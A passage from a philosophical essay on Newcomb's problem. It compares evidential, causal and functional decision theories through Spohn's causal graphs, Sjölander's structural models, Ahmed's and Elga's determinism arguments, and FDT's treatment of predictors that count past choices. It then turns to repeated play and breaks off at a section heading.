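Philosophers say that the beliefs and desires *screen off* the act from the forecast.

Suppose that half of all players are inclined to one-box and half to two-box, that 99% of each group act on their inclination, and that the predictor reads inclinations perfectly. A player who does not know her own inclination should give box B a 99% chance of being full if she one-boxes and a 1% chance if she two-boxes, so EDT recommends one-boxing. If she notices that she is inclined to one-box, she can be sure that box B is full whatever she does. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If she notices that she is inclined to two-box, the values are $0 and $1,000. Either way, EDT recommends two-boxing without using any causal notions, which was part of the attraction for Eells.

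The defence requires an agent who knows her beliefs and desires and bases her choice on them. Lewis and Pollock objected that decision theory should also apply to people who do not fit this description. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her beliefs and desires but not how they lead to her choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, for example, her act may still give her evidence about the forecast. Eells answered with a dynamic version of the defence, which models how the agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. Sobel replied that EDT and CDT still did not agree in every problem, and that where they agreed, EDT recommended the right act for the wrong reasons.

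Simon Huttegger worked out the reconciliation for Newcomb's problem in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A predictor that simulates the agent plausibly does know more. In the example above, it would also foresee which 1% of players go against their inclination, so a player who felt inclined to one-box but took both boxes should expect box B to be empty. EDT's advice therefore depends on whether the predictor knows the agent better than she knows herself, and she may be unable to find this out.

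Some philosophers hold that EDT should recommend two-boxing against every predictor, because a deliberating agent should treat her act as evidentially independent of the past. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses what Ahmed considers the best argument for this view. During deliberation, "What will I do?" supposedly amounts to "What should I do?" A gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble again, but they give her no reason to gamble, so she should ignore them when she asks what she will do. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be insensitive to such evidence. Schwarz also rejects the argument, because an agent can think that a forecast of one-boxing makes it likely that she will one-box without treating the forecast as a reason to do so. That seems right, so defenders of EDT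 cannot avoid the correlation simply by declaring it irrelevant to deliberation.

### Spohn's case for one-boxing under CDT

Under CDT, the agent two-boxes however well she knows herself, because she can no longer control the common cause of her act and the forecast. That cause is usually taken to be her earlier disposition, and whether she should have changed it beforehand is a separate question. This reasoning assumes that the common cause is not the decision she is making now.

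After decades as a convinced two-boxer, Spohn rejects this assumption in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). He adds a variable for the agent's decision to the ordinary decision graph, which shows only the act. By "decision" he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

Spohn explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay a person $10,000 if, by midnight, she forms the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, the scan is over by then and she has no reason to drink. But if she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking. Getting $10,000 and a few hours of illness is better than getting neither, so she should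 decide to drink. Spohn counts her as having decided only if she also refuses to reconsider.

For Newcomb's problem, Eells had drawn a graph in which some earlier cause lies behind both the decision and the forecast:

earlier cause → forecast

earlier cause → decision → act

An agent who knows her decision learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she two-boxes. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause:

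decision → forecast → contents of box B → payoff

decision → act → payoff

All these arrows are causal. Deciding to one-box causes the predictor to fill box B and costs the agent only $1,000, so CDT recommends it. When Spohn leaves the decision out of the graph, he draws an arrow from the act to the forecast, but this arrow reflects only their common cause, not any influence of the act on the past. He treats smoking the same way. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, people with the gene may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should neither want to smoke nor do it.

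Spohn's graph has the same shape as Fiona's in FDT, but it starts from a mental event instead of a mathematical function. He therefore needs no counterpossibles, but the event has to happen before the forecast. In the usual problem, the agent deliberates after the forecast, so she seems to decide too late. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates. Similarly, people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them.

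He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak. If the agent discovers that she has been committed to two-boxing, she cannot go back and decide differently. If she was undecided during the examination, the predictor had no decision to detect. The argument is much better suited to the toxin puzzle, where the person hears the offer before midnight. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, using causal networks supplemented with non-causal knowledge.

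### When the agent's theory influences the forecast

Another approach puts the agent's decision theory into the causal graph. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations, a standard tool in statistics. Each equation determines one variable from its direct causes and a random term, which stands for everything else that affects it. An agent is one complete set of values for these random terms, and a population is a distribution over such sets. Each agent also has her own model of the population, which may be wrong. Sjölander defines three theories by how they tell her to use it:

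- EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average payoff among people who in fact do *a*.
- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*.
- Personal decision theory (PDT): choose the act that the agent expects to have the highest payoff for her in particular, if an intervention made her do it.

PDT is Sjölander's own proposal. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off. If everyone follows CDT with accurate beliefs about the averages, everyone smokes, including the 40% it harms, whereas if everyone follows PDT with accurate beliefs about themselves, only the 60% who benefit smoke.

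Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He measures a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker, perhaps through education, got the whole population to follow it. He proves that if the agents' models are correct and a person's decision theory affects her payoff only through her act, PDT does best by this measure and CDT does at least as well as EDT.

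Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. In Sjölander's model, the predictor uses background factors such as age, sex and education, but it may also observe effects of the agent's decision theory, such as her eye movements, body language or neural activity. The model has an arrow to the forecast from the theory but not from the act. CDT and PDT both recommend two-boxing. (The paper once has "CDT or EDT" here, but its equations have CDT and PDT.) EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough, which with the usual prizes again means *r*₁ + *r*₂ > 1.001.

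Let Δ be the amount by which a forecast of two-boxing would be more probable if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act are equally likely to lead to a forecast of two-boxing. The average payoff under EDT then exceeds the average under CDT by

1,000,000Δ − 1,000 dollars.

CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. If the predictor looks only at nationality, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. EDT's followers therefore do better only if their theory influences the forecast, but EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the act correlates strongly enough with the forecast. That correlation can be strong enough even when the predictor looks only at nationality, and EDT's followers then lose $1,000 by one-boxing.

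Sjölander also considers theories that choose at random. As in Neal's three simulations, an agent who two-boxes very occasionally can earn slightly more than one who always one-boxes, provided that this hardly affects the forecast.

The model needs only ordinary causes, but its assumption that the agents' beliefs are correct is odd. If everyone follows EDT and one-boxes, there are no two-boxers and so no average payoff for them. The averages that EDT uses describe the population before the policy-maker intervened. The model also assumes that agents act independently of one another, so it does not cover twins in a prisoner's dilemma. More importantly, the policy-maker intervenes before the forecast and the agent chooses after it, so a causal decision theorist could recommend that schools teach EDT and still take both boxes herself.

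### The laws of nature as a perfect predictor

If the world is deterministic, its state at any past time together with the laws of nature fixes everything anyone does later. The past and the laws are then related to an agent's act as an infallible forecast would be, although nobody has made one. Ahmed used this to construct problems in which following CDT seems to be a mistake.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents one case, a bet on the past, in which an agent who is certain of determinism can either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

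| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Keep arm down** | win $1 | lose $10 |

The agent cannot influence what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, and raising her arm is worth $9 more whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends raising it. But she knows that if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down, and Ahmed and Kment agree.

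In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz thinks the case is much like Newcomb's problem. P is in effect a forecast that the agent will keep her arm down, and she has no control over whether it was made. Schwarz is therefore inclined to raise his arm. He also suspects that the wording of the bet affects people's intuitions. If the bookmaker settles it by looking at the agent's arm, the payoff depends on her act, and according to CDT she should keep her arm down. The same is true if P means only that the past causes her to keep it down, because she could make that false by raising her arm. Without these confusions, a committed two-boxer has little reason to be troubled by the case.

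Schwarz takes Ahmed's other problem much more seriously. An agent is confident that a deterministic theory, D, is true, and she cares only about telling the truth. Raising her hand affirms D, and keeping it down denies D. Surely she should affirm it, but CDT never ranks affirming D above denying it, however good her evidence for D is. To see why, let H be the claim that the past was such that, according to D, she raises her hand. CDT treats H as outside her influence, so H has the same probability, *h*, whichever act she supposes. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so the probability that she affirms a truth is at most *h*. If she keeps her hand down, D must be false whenever H is true, so the probability that she denies a falsehood is at least *h*.

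### Elga's proof

Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this into a dilemma. Causal decision theorists want to say that a person who cares only about the truth, and who is confident of a deterministic theory, must say that the theory is true. They also want to say that she must take both boxes when two-boxing causally dominates. Elga proves that no "suppositional" decision theory allows both answers. A suppositional theory values an act by averaging over outcomes, using the probabilities the agent has when she supposes that she performs it. EDT and the usual versions of CDT are both suppositional.

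The proof uses the same two acts in two problems. In the first, raising her hand is a bet that D is true, and keeping it down is a bet of the same size that D is false. In the second, she receives $1,000,000 if H is true and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down, so keeping it down is the equivalent of two-boxing. Her probabilities when she supposes each act are:

| | D and H true | D true, H false | D false, H true | D and H false |
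|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supposing she raises her hand** | *a* | 0 | *b* | *c* |
| **Supposing she keeps it down** | 0 | *e* | *d* | *f* |

The zeros are there because D and H together imply that she raises her hand, and D without H implies that she keeps it down. Elga assumes that the other probabilities are positive. She prefers to bet on D only if

*a* > *d* + *f*.

H has probability *a* + *b* if she raises her hand and *d* if she keeps it down. To prefer two-boxing however small the extra prize is compared with the million, she needs

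*a* + *b* ≤ *d*.

The first condition makes *a* greater than *d*, and the second makes it smaller, so she cannot satisfy both.

For example, suppose she gives D a probability of 0.9 whichever act she supposes, so that she bets on D. H then has a probability of at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most 0.1 if she keeps it down, so one-boxing is worth at least $900,000 and two-boxing at most $101,000. By keeping the laws fixed, she has made the past depend on her act, which gives her a reason to one-box. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must answer no to one of his questions or give up suppositional theories.

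### Fusco's reply

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems, but an agent's probabilities can change as she deliberates, and under CDT the values of her acts can change with them. Philosophers call this decision dependence.

In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. From long habit, she starts out 75% confident that she will stay and that the money is in Hoboken. Staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it, which makes staying look even better. On Skyrms's account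 of deliberation, she ends up certain that she will stay. (Fusco prefers a more permissive theory that would also let her go, since once she is on her way she will expect to find the $15.)

Now suppose she faces a different predictor, which has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem. Going is worth $5 more whatever she believes, so she goes, and on the way she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it. She starts both problems with the same opinions but chooses differently. No single set of probabilities supports both choices, but by the time she acts, her probabilities in the two problems are different.

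If she faced both predictors at once, the prizes would add up and neither act would dominate. Going would be better only if her probability of going was above 0.2. CDT's commitment to two-boxing would not settle what she should do.

Fusco applies the same reasoning to Elga's problems. In the bet on D, the agent can become confident that she will raise her hand and therefore that H is true. In the Newcomb problem, she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down and that H is false.

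The New Jersey example works, but it is doubtful that the solution carries over to deterministic laws. If the agent treats H as outside her influence, denying D is at least as good as affirming it for every value of *h*, so changing *h* through deliberation cannot make affirming D better. The cases differ because a human predictor who makes a mistake still exists, whereas a deterministic theory that wrongly predicts even one act is false. To affirm D, the agent apparently has to let the past vary with her act in the first problem but keep it fixed in the second. Fusco says her approach need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, but the bet on D seems to require an answer.

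### Changing the past, the laws or the theory

Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that in a deterministic world, if someone had acted differently, the past would have been different too. If CDT uses conditionals of this kind, it tells the agent to affirm D and to keep her arm down in the bet on the past. Schwarz objects that keeping her arm down does not bring about the past she hopes for, so it is unclear why that is the better act. Kment adds a bet with the same payoffs in which P is about the laws instead of the past. An agent who holds the laws fixed will raise her arm in that bet, although she again knows that doing so will lose her $1.

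Joyce answers that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible and the agent has no real decision to make, so she should consider only the possibility that D is false. But Schwarz points out that Joyce ends up defending the advice to deny D. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do, because the supposition that CDT requires is undefined for these propositions. This avoids the bad advice, but it gives no advice to someone who just wants to tell the truth about a well-supported theory.

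Kment combines EDT and CDT. The agent should evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside her causal influence determine her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they do not, and then average the results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. This gives the answers Kment wants in Ahmed's cases, but it recommends one-boxing in some Newcomb problems. With the usual prizes, even a small probability of determinism could be enough to recommend one-boxing, because EDT favours it by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by only $1,000. Many two-boxers would think this concedes too much.

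Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren developed a version of CDT that uses impossible worlds, an idea Schwarz had also suggested. In such a world, the agent can act differently even though the past and the laws that rule this out stay the same. That would let her affirm D and still two-box, but a causal decision theorist who relies on this version needs to explain how to reason from impossible suppositions, just as a follower of FDT does.

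## What is a predictor tracking when it judges by past choices?

People mostly forecast one another's choices from past behaviour, and a predictor can do the same without simulating anyone. Suppose the agent has already played Newcomb's problem 100 times. Before the 101st game, the predictor counts how often she one-boxed. If she did so in more than half of the games, it forecasts one-boxing and puts the million in box B. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty. She then chooses in game 101, which is the last game.

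MacAskill mentioned a predictor that judges by past choices alongside the one that judges by nationality, and he took FDT to recommend two-boxing against both. Two proponents of FDT think the two predictors should be treated differently, but they disagree about why. One holds that Yudkowsky and Soares defined subjunctive dependence too narrowly, and offers a new definition. The other replies that the old definition already covers a predictor that uses past choices.

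### A definition based on source code

The old definition applies when two systems compute the same function. A predictor that counts past choices doesn't compute anything like the agent's decision function, but it may still learn something about how she decides and so forecast better than chance. According to the first proponent, such a predictor falls outside the definition even though its forecasts have the same effect as a simulator's.

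The new definition refers to source code, the program that an artificial agent runs. Suppose a designer picks an agent's code and then sends the agent to meet a predictor. The predictor subjunctively depends on the agent to the extent that its forecasts use correlations that the designer cannot confound by the choice of code. Confounding a correlation means breaking it, so that the forecast no longer correlates with the act.

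The proponent gives eye colour as an example of a correlation that does break. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at people's eyes. The designer can install code that two-boxes whatever the agent's eye colour. A brown-eyed agent then leaves with $1,001,000 and a blue-eyed one with $1,000, each $1,000 more than one-boxing would have earned. The code has no influence on the forecast, so there is no subjunctive dependence, however strong the correlation is among other people.

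The counting predictor is harder to fool. If the designer installs code that always one-boxes, the agent one-boxes 100 times and finds the million in game 101. If the code always two-boxes, the agent has no record of one-boxing, so box B is empty. The forecast thus depends on which of these two programs the designer chooses, even though the predictor never sees the code.

This definition is attractive because experimenters could measure the dependence by installing different programs and noting the forecasts. It also requires no impossible suppositions, since a designer can choose between programs. But Fiona, who follows FDT, supposes a different output for the program she already runs instead of choosing between programs as the designer does. A causal decision theorist can agree with everything about the designer and still two-box, because by game 101 the agent can no longer choose the code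 that produced the record.

### One function, 101 choices

The second proponent accepts that the counting predictor has no model of the agent's decision function. But the agent herself ran that function in each of the first 100 games, and she runs it again in game 101. Her earlier selves and her present self therefore compute the same function, as the old definition requires. The forecast depends on the earlier choices in the ordinary causal way, because the predictor counted them. The graph has two chains:

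output of the decision function → choices in games 1 to 100 → record → forecast → contents of box B → payoff

output of the decision function → choice in game 101 → payoff

Fiona one-boxes because she sets the variable at the start of both chains. If the output is one-boxing, all her earlier selves one-boxed, the predictor filled box B, and she gets $1,000,000. If the output is two-boxing, they all two-boxed and she gets $1,000.

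The first chain combines a dependence on a function with several causal steps. Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly object to that, because their own graph for the ordinary problem does the same.

The second proponent also argues more generally that a decision function can affect the world only where something computes at least part of it. If the function affects both the forecast and the later act, something must have computed it twice, so the old definition applies. This seems right, and it removes the supposed requirement that the predictor do the computing. However, it establishes only that the record depends on the function. A function can have a different output for every input, and the agent in game 101 is choosing just one of those outputs.

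### If the agent cannot tell the games apart

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona cannot imagine her decision function having one output today and another tomorrow "on the same input". They do not require it to have the same output on different inputs, and a decision function that did would be useless. The graph with a single starting point does not show that the output can vary with the input. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss a predictor who counts past choices, so the advice below is an inference from their definition.

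Write *f* for the decision function and *x*ₙ for its input in game *n*, which includes what she then believes and observes. The choices that the predictor counted are

*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, *f*(*x*₁₀₀),

and the choice that the agent is now making is *f*(*x*₁₀₁).

Suppose she cannot tell the games apart. Each time, she finds herself in the same room with the same instructions and no memory of having played before. All 101 inputs are then the same, so there is only one output to set. Supposing that it is two-boxing means supposing that she two-boxed 100 times already. The second proponent's graph is correct for this case, and one-boxing in game 101 is worth $1,000,000 against $1,000 for two-boxing. She should one-box even if she counts the $1,000 that she gives up in each earlier game. Assuming that what was in the earlier boxes did not depend on her choices, one-boxing throughout leaves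 her better off by

$1,000,000 − 101 × $1,000 = $899,000.

In this case one earlier game would be enough to predict the agent's choice, so the predictor doesn't need to look at 100. A deterministic function that receives the same input every time could not produce a mixed record, such as 60 one-boxings and 40 two-boxings. If an agent's record is mixed, either something that affected her choice differed between the games or she decides partly at random.

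Like Neal's participant, who could not tell whether she was real or simulated, she doesn't know whether she is in game 101 or in one of the games that the predictor will count. CDT recommends two-boxing here, although the same kind of uncertainty leads it to recommend one-boxing in Neal's case. Carl, who follows CDT, considers changing one act at a time. Changing a single counted choice alters the forecast only if he one-boxes in exactly 50 of the other 99 games, and an agent who always receives the same input one-boxes in all of them or in none.

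If the predictor counted only one earlier game, Carl would think it 50% likely that he was playing that game now. One-boxing would then have an expected causal benefit of

0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000,

and he would one-box. With 100 games to count, only someone who supposes that all her choices change together has a reason to one-box. So the indistinguishable games are a real case of what FDT adds to CDT, and the predictor needs no simulation for it.

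### If she knows that this is game 101

Most players would know roughly how often they had played. If the agent knows that this is game 101, that fact is part of *x*₁₀₁ and was not part of any earlier input. Fiona then needs a separate variable for each input, as she does when box B is transparent, and the graph becomes

*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*₁₀₀) → record → forecast → contents of box B → payoff

*f*(*x*₁₀₁) → choice in game 101 → payoff

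The chains no longer share a starting point, so setting Fiona's output for game 101 does not change what is in box B. She two-boxes for the same reason as Carl.

She also two-boxes if she remembers one-boxing in all 100 games and can work out that the million is there. This is consistent with her leaving the $1,000 behind when box B is transparent and full, because the forecast in that case was about what she would do on seeing a full box. The counting predictor only adds up choices she made in other circumstances, without taking into account what she would do after 100 one-boxings.

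EDT gives the same advice if she remembers her choices, because she then learns nothing new about box B from her act. If she knows which game she is playing but has forgotten her earlier choices, EDT recommends one-boxing as long as her present choice is good evidence of them. Her record is then like the untested gene, and EDT and FDT disagree unless something links the output for game 101 to the outputs for the earlier games.

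### What could link the outputs?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such links between decisions in other examples. In one, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. Carl, in this position, always skips because he doesn't think that going today will make him go next week. Fiona goes because she sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's, and so expects to choose the same way both times. In another example, ten people must each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 only if all ten do. Followers of FDT all vote because they expect one another to reason in the same way.

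Subjunctive dependence should require only that the inputs do not differ in any way that matters to the decision. If it required identical inputs, it would hardly ever occur outside thought experiments. No two of those voters have exactly the same beliefs, each person's beliefs change from week to week, and even a simulated agent will rarely share every passing thought with the real one.

It is unclear whether the number of the game matters. Games 1 to 100 resemble the visits to the gym, since one-boxing in any of them adds one to the count. One-boxing in game 101 adds nothing to any count, and an agent who thinks about consequences will notice this. But she might instead treat every game as the same question, whether to take one box or two from a reliable predictor, and answer it once. The number would then not affect her decision, and all 101 outputs would be the same.

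Both ways of deciding are self-consistent. If she ignores the number, her output for game 101 varies with the whole record, so she should one-box, and she doesn't need the number to reach that answer. If her choice depends on the number, the record stays the same whatever she chooses in game 101, so she should two-box, and she was right to use the number. If she is unsure which case describes her, she can use the same threshold as for a possible simulation and one-box if she gives the first case a probability above one in a thousand. But her decision whether to use the number also determines which case she is in.

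The definition does not settle which she should do. As Schwarz points out, Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes when the agent supposes a different output. For an exact simulation, the missing step seems obvious, because the simulation has the same input. For a record, she also has to know how supposing a different output for her input affects the function's outputs for 100 other inputs. Similarly, someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 has to work out what 6288 + 1049 would then be.

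A reader of the second proponent's reply objected that a person's physical behaviour, including what she would do in other circumstances, determines which function describes her, not the reverse. The proponent answered that a brain carries out some decision procedure, which determines what the body does. That is true, but her past choices don't show which procedure it is. A hundred one-boxings fit a function that always one-boxes as well as they fit one that switches to two-boxing at game 101. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing assumes the first function. It is tracking how she answered earlier versions of the question, which is a guide to her answer now only if she treats the versions alike.

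### One act or a whole policy

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy instead of an act. A policy fixes an act for every input, so Fiona can compare complete plans for the 101 games and then follow the best plan in whichever game she is playing. These are the simplest four:

| Games 1 to 100 | Game 101 | Forecast for game 101 | Payoff in game 101 |
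|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | One-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Two-boxing | $0 |

The payoffs are the four possible outcomes of the original problem. If Fiona cannot tell the games apart, only the first two plans are available to her, and she one-boxes. If she knows the number of each game, the best plan is the third, in which she one-boxes until the predictor has finished counting and then takes both boxes. She no longer has to guess how one output would affect the others, because she sets them all together.

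So an agent who knows the number of the game will two-box in game 101 if she chooses a whole policy, and will also do so if she chooses a single act, unless the outputs go together. The two methods differ in the earlier games. Suppose Fiona is in game 57, chooses only her output for that game, and expects to two-box in all the others. One-boxing now would cost her $1,000 and leave the count far below 51, so she two-boxes. If she reasons like this every time, the box will be empty in game 101. If she chooses a policy instead, she can set 51 one-boxings at once, giving up $51,000 in the earlier games to gain $1,000,000 in the last. She could do nearly as well by treating the first 100 games like visits to the gym, but only if she is entitled to assume that those outputs go together.

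A smaller puzzle shows why that assumption cannot always be made. A machine copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If copy 1 concludes that its choosing A means copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry the same holds for B, and both options are worth nothing. If it concludes that its choosing A means copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A, but copy 2 may reason the same way and also choose A. An agent who chooses a policy can avoid this problem by selecting "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", provided that both copies break ties between equally good policies in the same way.

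Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they can tell, the difference between acts and policies matters only in problems with several agents. The 101 games are an exception unless the agent's successive selves count as several agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares might say.

However, the best plan doesn't support FDT in particular. If Carl could bind himself before game 1, he would adopt it too, because the counted choices cause the forecast and the last choice doesn't. The plan also makes the predictor wrong, so a predictor that counts past choices can be reliable only about people who don't distinguish the games it counts from the game in which they collect. An agent who hears that it has been right about 99% of players learns that few of them made this distinction, but she may still be able to make it herself.

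### Where the two definitions differ

The old and new definitions agree about simulating and trait-based predictors. For a record-based predictor, the answer depends on whether the agent can tell the games apart.

| Predictor | Old definition: do two systems compute the same function? | New definition: does the correlation survive any choice of code? |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulating** | Yes, the agent and the predictor's model of her | Yes, if the simulation is accurate for any code |
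| **Trait-based** | No | No, code that ignores the trait breaks it |
| **Record-based, games look alike** | Yes, the agent and her earlier selves | Yes, the same code produces the record and the present choice |
| **Record-based, agent knows the number** | Yes, but on different inputs | No, code that switches in game 101 breaks it |

In the last row, the old definition, read literally, still makes the record and the present choice depend on one function. This does not help an agent choosing a single act, because she can change her output for game 101 without changing the record. The new definition gives a more useful answer here, since a designer can write code that one-boxes 100 times and then two-boxes. Its proponent later endorsed this answer for agents who can change strategy.

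The new definition must require the designer to choose the code before the predictor gathers its evidence. That means before the simulation runs or, for a record-based predictor, before game 1. If the designer could replace the code later, even a perfect simulation of the old code would be useless, and no predictor would count as depending on an agent.

The definitions differ more seriously about the prisoner and her psychological twin. Under the old definition, the twins' choices depend on one function because both compute it. Under the new definition, there is no dependence, because a designer who picks the code for only one twin can make her defect while the other still cooperates, which breaks the correlation. The second proponent had complained that the new definition mentions only predictors, although subjunctive dependence need not involve a forecast. Letting the designer choose the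 code for both twins would restore the dependence, but the designer would first have to know which other agents to include. That is easy for exact copies, but including a friend who reasons in much the same way raises the original problem of near copies.

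## What does repeated play change?

In game 101, the agent was choosing for the last time, so her choice could not affect a later forecast. But if the predictor relies on her record, every choice before the last helps cause later forecasts, and a causal decision theorist can one-box for that reason alone.

### Ten rounds

Suppose the agent plays ten rounds, knows that there are ten, and wants as much money in total as possible. One predictor always forecasts that she will repeat her last choice. In round 1 it has no last choice to go by, and it fills box B. Another predictor simulates her perfectly before every round. Three plans then earn these totals:

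| Plan | Last-choice predictor | Perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box in every round** | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| **Two-box in every round** | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |
| **Two-box only in round 10** | $10,001,000 | $9,001,000 |

Against the last-choice predictor, two-boxing throughout yields $1,001,000 in round 1 and $1,000 in each of the next nine rounds. An agent who waits until round 10 to two-box finds a full box in all ten rounds, because the forecast for round 10 comes from her choice in round 9. If she follows the same plan against the simulator, it predicts her switch and the box is empty in round 10. She then earns $999,000 less than she would by one-boxing throughout.

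Carl, who follows CDT, earns $10,001,000 from the last-choice predictor over ten rounds. In each of the first nine rounds, one-boxing costs him $1,000 and causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the next box. In round 10 there is no next box, so he takes both boxes. Eve, who follows EDT, does the same if she remembers her last choice, and so does Fiona, who follows FDT, if she chooses a whole policy.

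Backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back from there, supports this plan. Carl knows that he will two-box in round 10 whatever happens, but his choice in round 9 still determines what he finds in box B in round 10. If box B is full in round 9, one-boxing gives him $1,000,000 in that round and $1,001,000 in the next, while two-boxing gives him $1,001,000 and then $1,000. One-boxing is $999,000 better, and the difference is the same if box B is empty in round 9. One-boxing is also better in round 8 and every earlier round, by the same calculation.

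The argument does undermine cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because there the opponent also reasons backwards. Each player expects the other to defect in the last round regardless of what came before, so cooperating in the round before that gains nothing, and so on back to the start. Spohn accepts this argument for a known number of rounds, given full rationality and enough common knowledge. The last-choice predictor follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and does not reason backwards.

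Schwarz's *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* gives an example with 100 rounds. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns $1,005, while one who always defects earns $510. Schwarz concludes that these rounds are not true prisoner's dilemmas for someone who wants the largest total. In a true one, defecting is better after counting everything the player cares about, so she should defect in every round, and she can see this without backward induction. Similarly, in a repeated Newcomb's problem, two-boxing in round 3 always yields $1,000 more in that round, but it does not dominate one-boxing for an agent who also wants a full box in round 4.

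Against the simulator, backward induction leads Carl to two-box in all ten rounds and leave with $10,000. He will two-box in round 10, and the simulator will foresee it, so nothing he does in round 9 can fill the last box. He therefore has no causal reason to one-box in round 9 either, and the same holds for every earlier round. Repetition helps him here only if one choice influences the next, perhaps by forming a habit. Suppose one-boxing in one round raises his probability of one-boxing in the next by *h*. A good simulation will reproduce the habit, so his expected payoff in the next round rises by $999,000*h*. That exceeds the $1,000 he gives up once *h* is slightly above one in a thousand.

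Carl doesn't need to know the number of rounds. If he has a probability *q* of meeting the last-choice predictor again, one-boxing now costs him $1,000 and has an expected benefit of $1,000,000*q*, so he one-boxes whenever *q* is above 0.001.

### How to beat a predictor that counts

The predictor in the 101 games forecast one-boxing if the agent had one-boxed in more than half of the earlier games. Suppose it instead makes a forecast before every game and adds each choice to the count. An agent who knows this can one-box just over half the time and take both boxes in the rest. The FDT proponent who drew the 101 games as a graph with a single starting point credits Nate Soares with this trick.

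For example, suppose there are 100 games and box B is full in the first. The agent one-boxes in games 1 and 2, two-boxes in game 3, and alternates from then on, except that she also two-boxes in game 100. Before each game after the first, her one-boxings outnumber her two-boxings, so box B is full every time. She two-boxes 50 times and earns

100 × $1,000,000 + 50 × $1,000 = $100,050,000,

which is an average of $1,000,500 per game. If the predictor leaves box B empty in game 1 because it has no record to go by, her average is $990,500. The one empty box matters less as the series gets longer, so the average approaches $1,000,500. In the long run she can't do better, because two-boxing more often would soon cost her a million dollars to gain a thousand.

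The exploit doesn't require subjunctive dependence. Carl can use it too, because his choices cause the count. If he knows how many games there are, he can work out the best plan by backward induction. The exploit also makes the predictor much less accurate. In the example, the predictor forecasts one-boxing 100 times and is right 50 times, which is no better than chance.

Alternating between one box and two is risky if the agent is unsure how the predictor works. Compared with always one-boxing, it gains about $500 per game if the predictor counts past choices. If the predictor is a perfect simulator, alternating earns an average of $500,500 per game, which is $499,500 less than always one-boxing. It is worth trying only if the probability of a simulator is below one in a thousand.

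### Does the predictor have to want anything?

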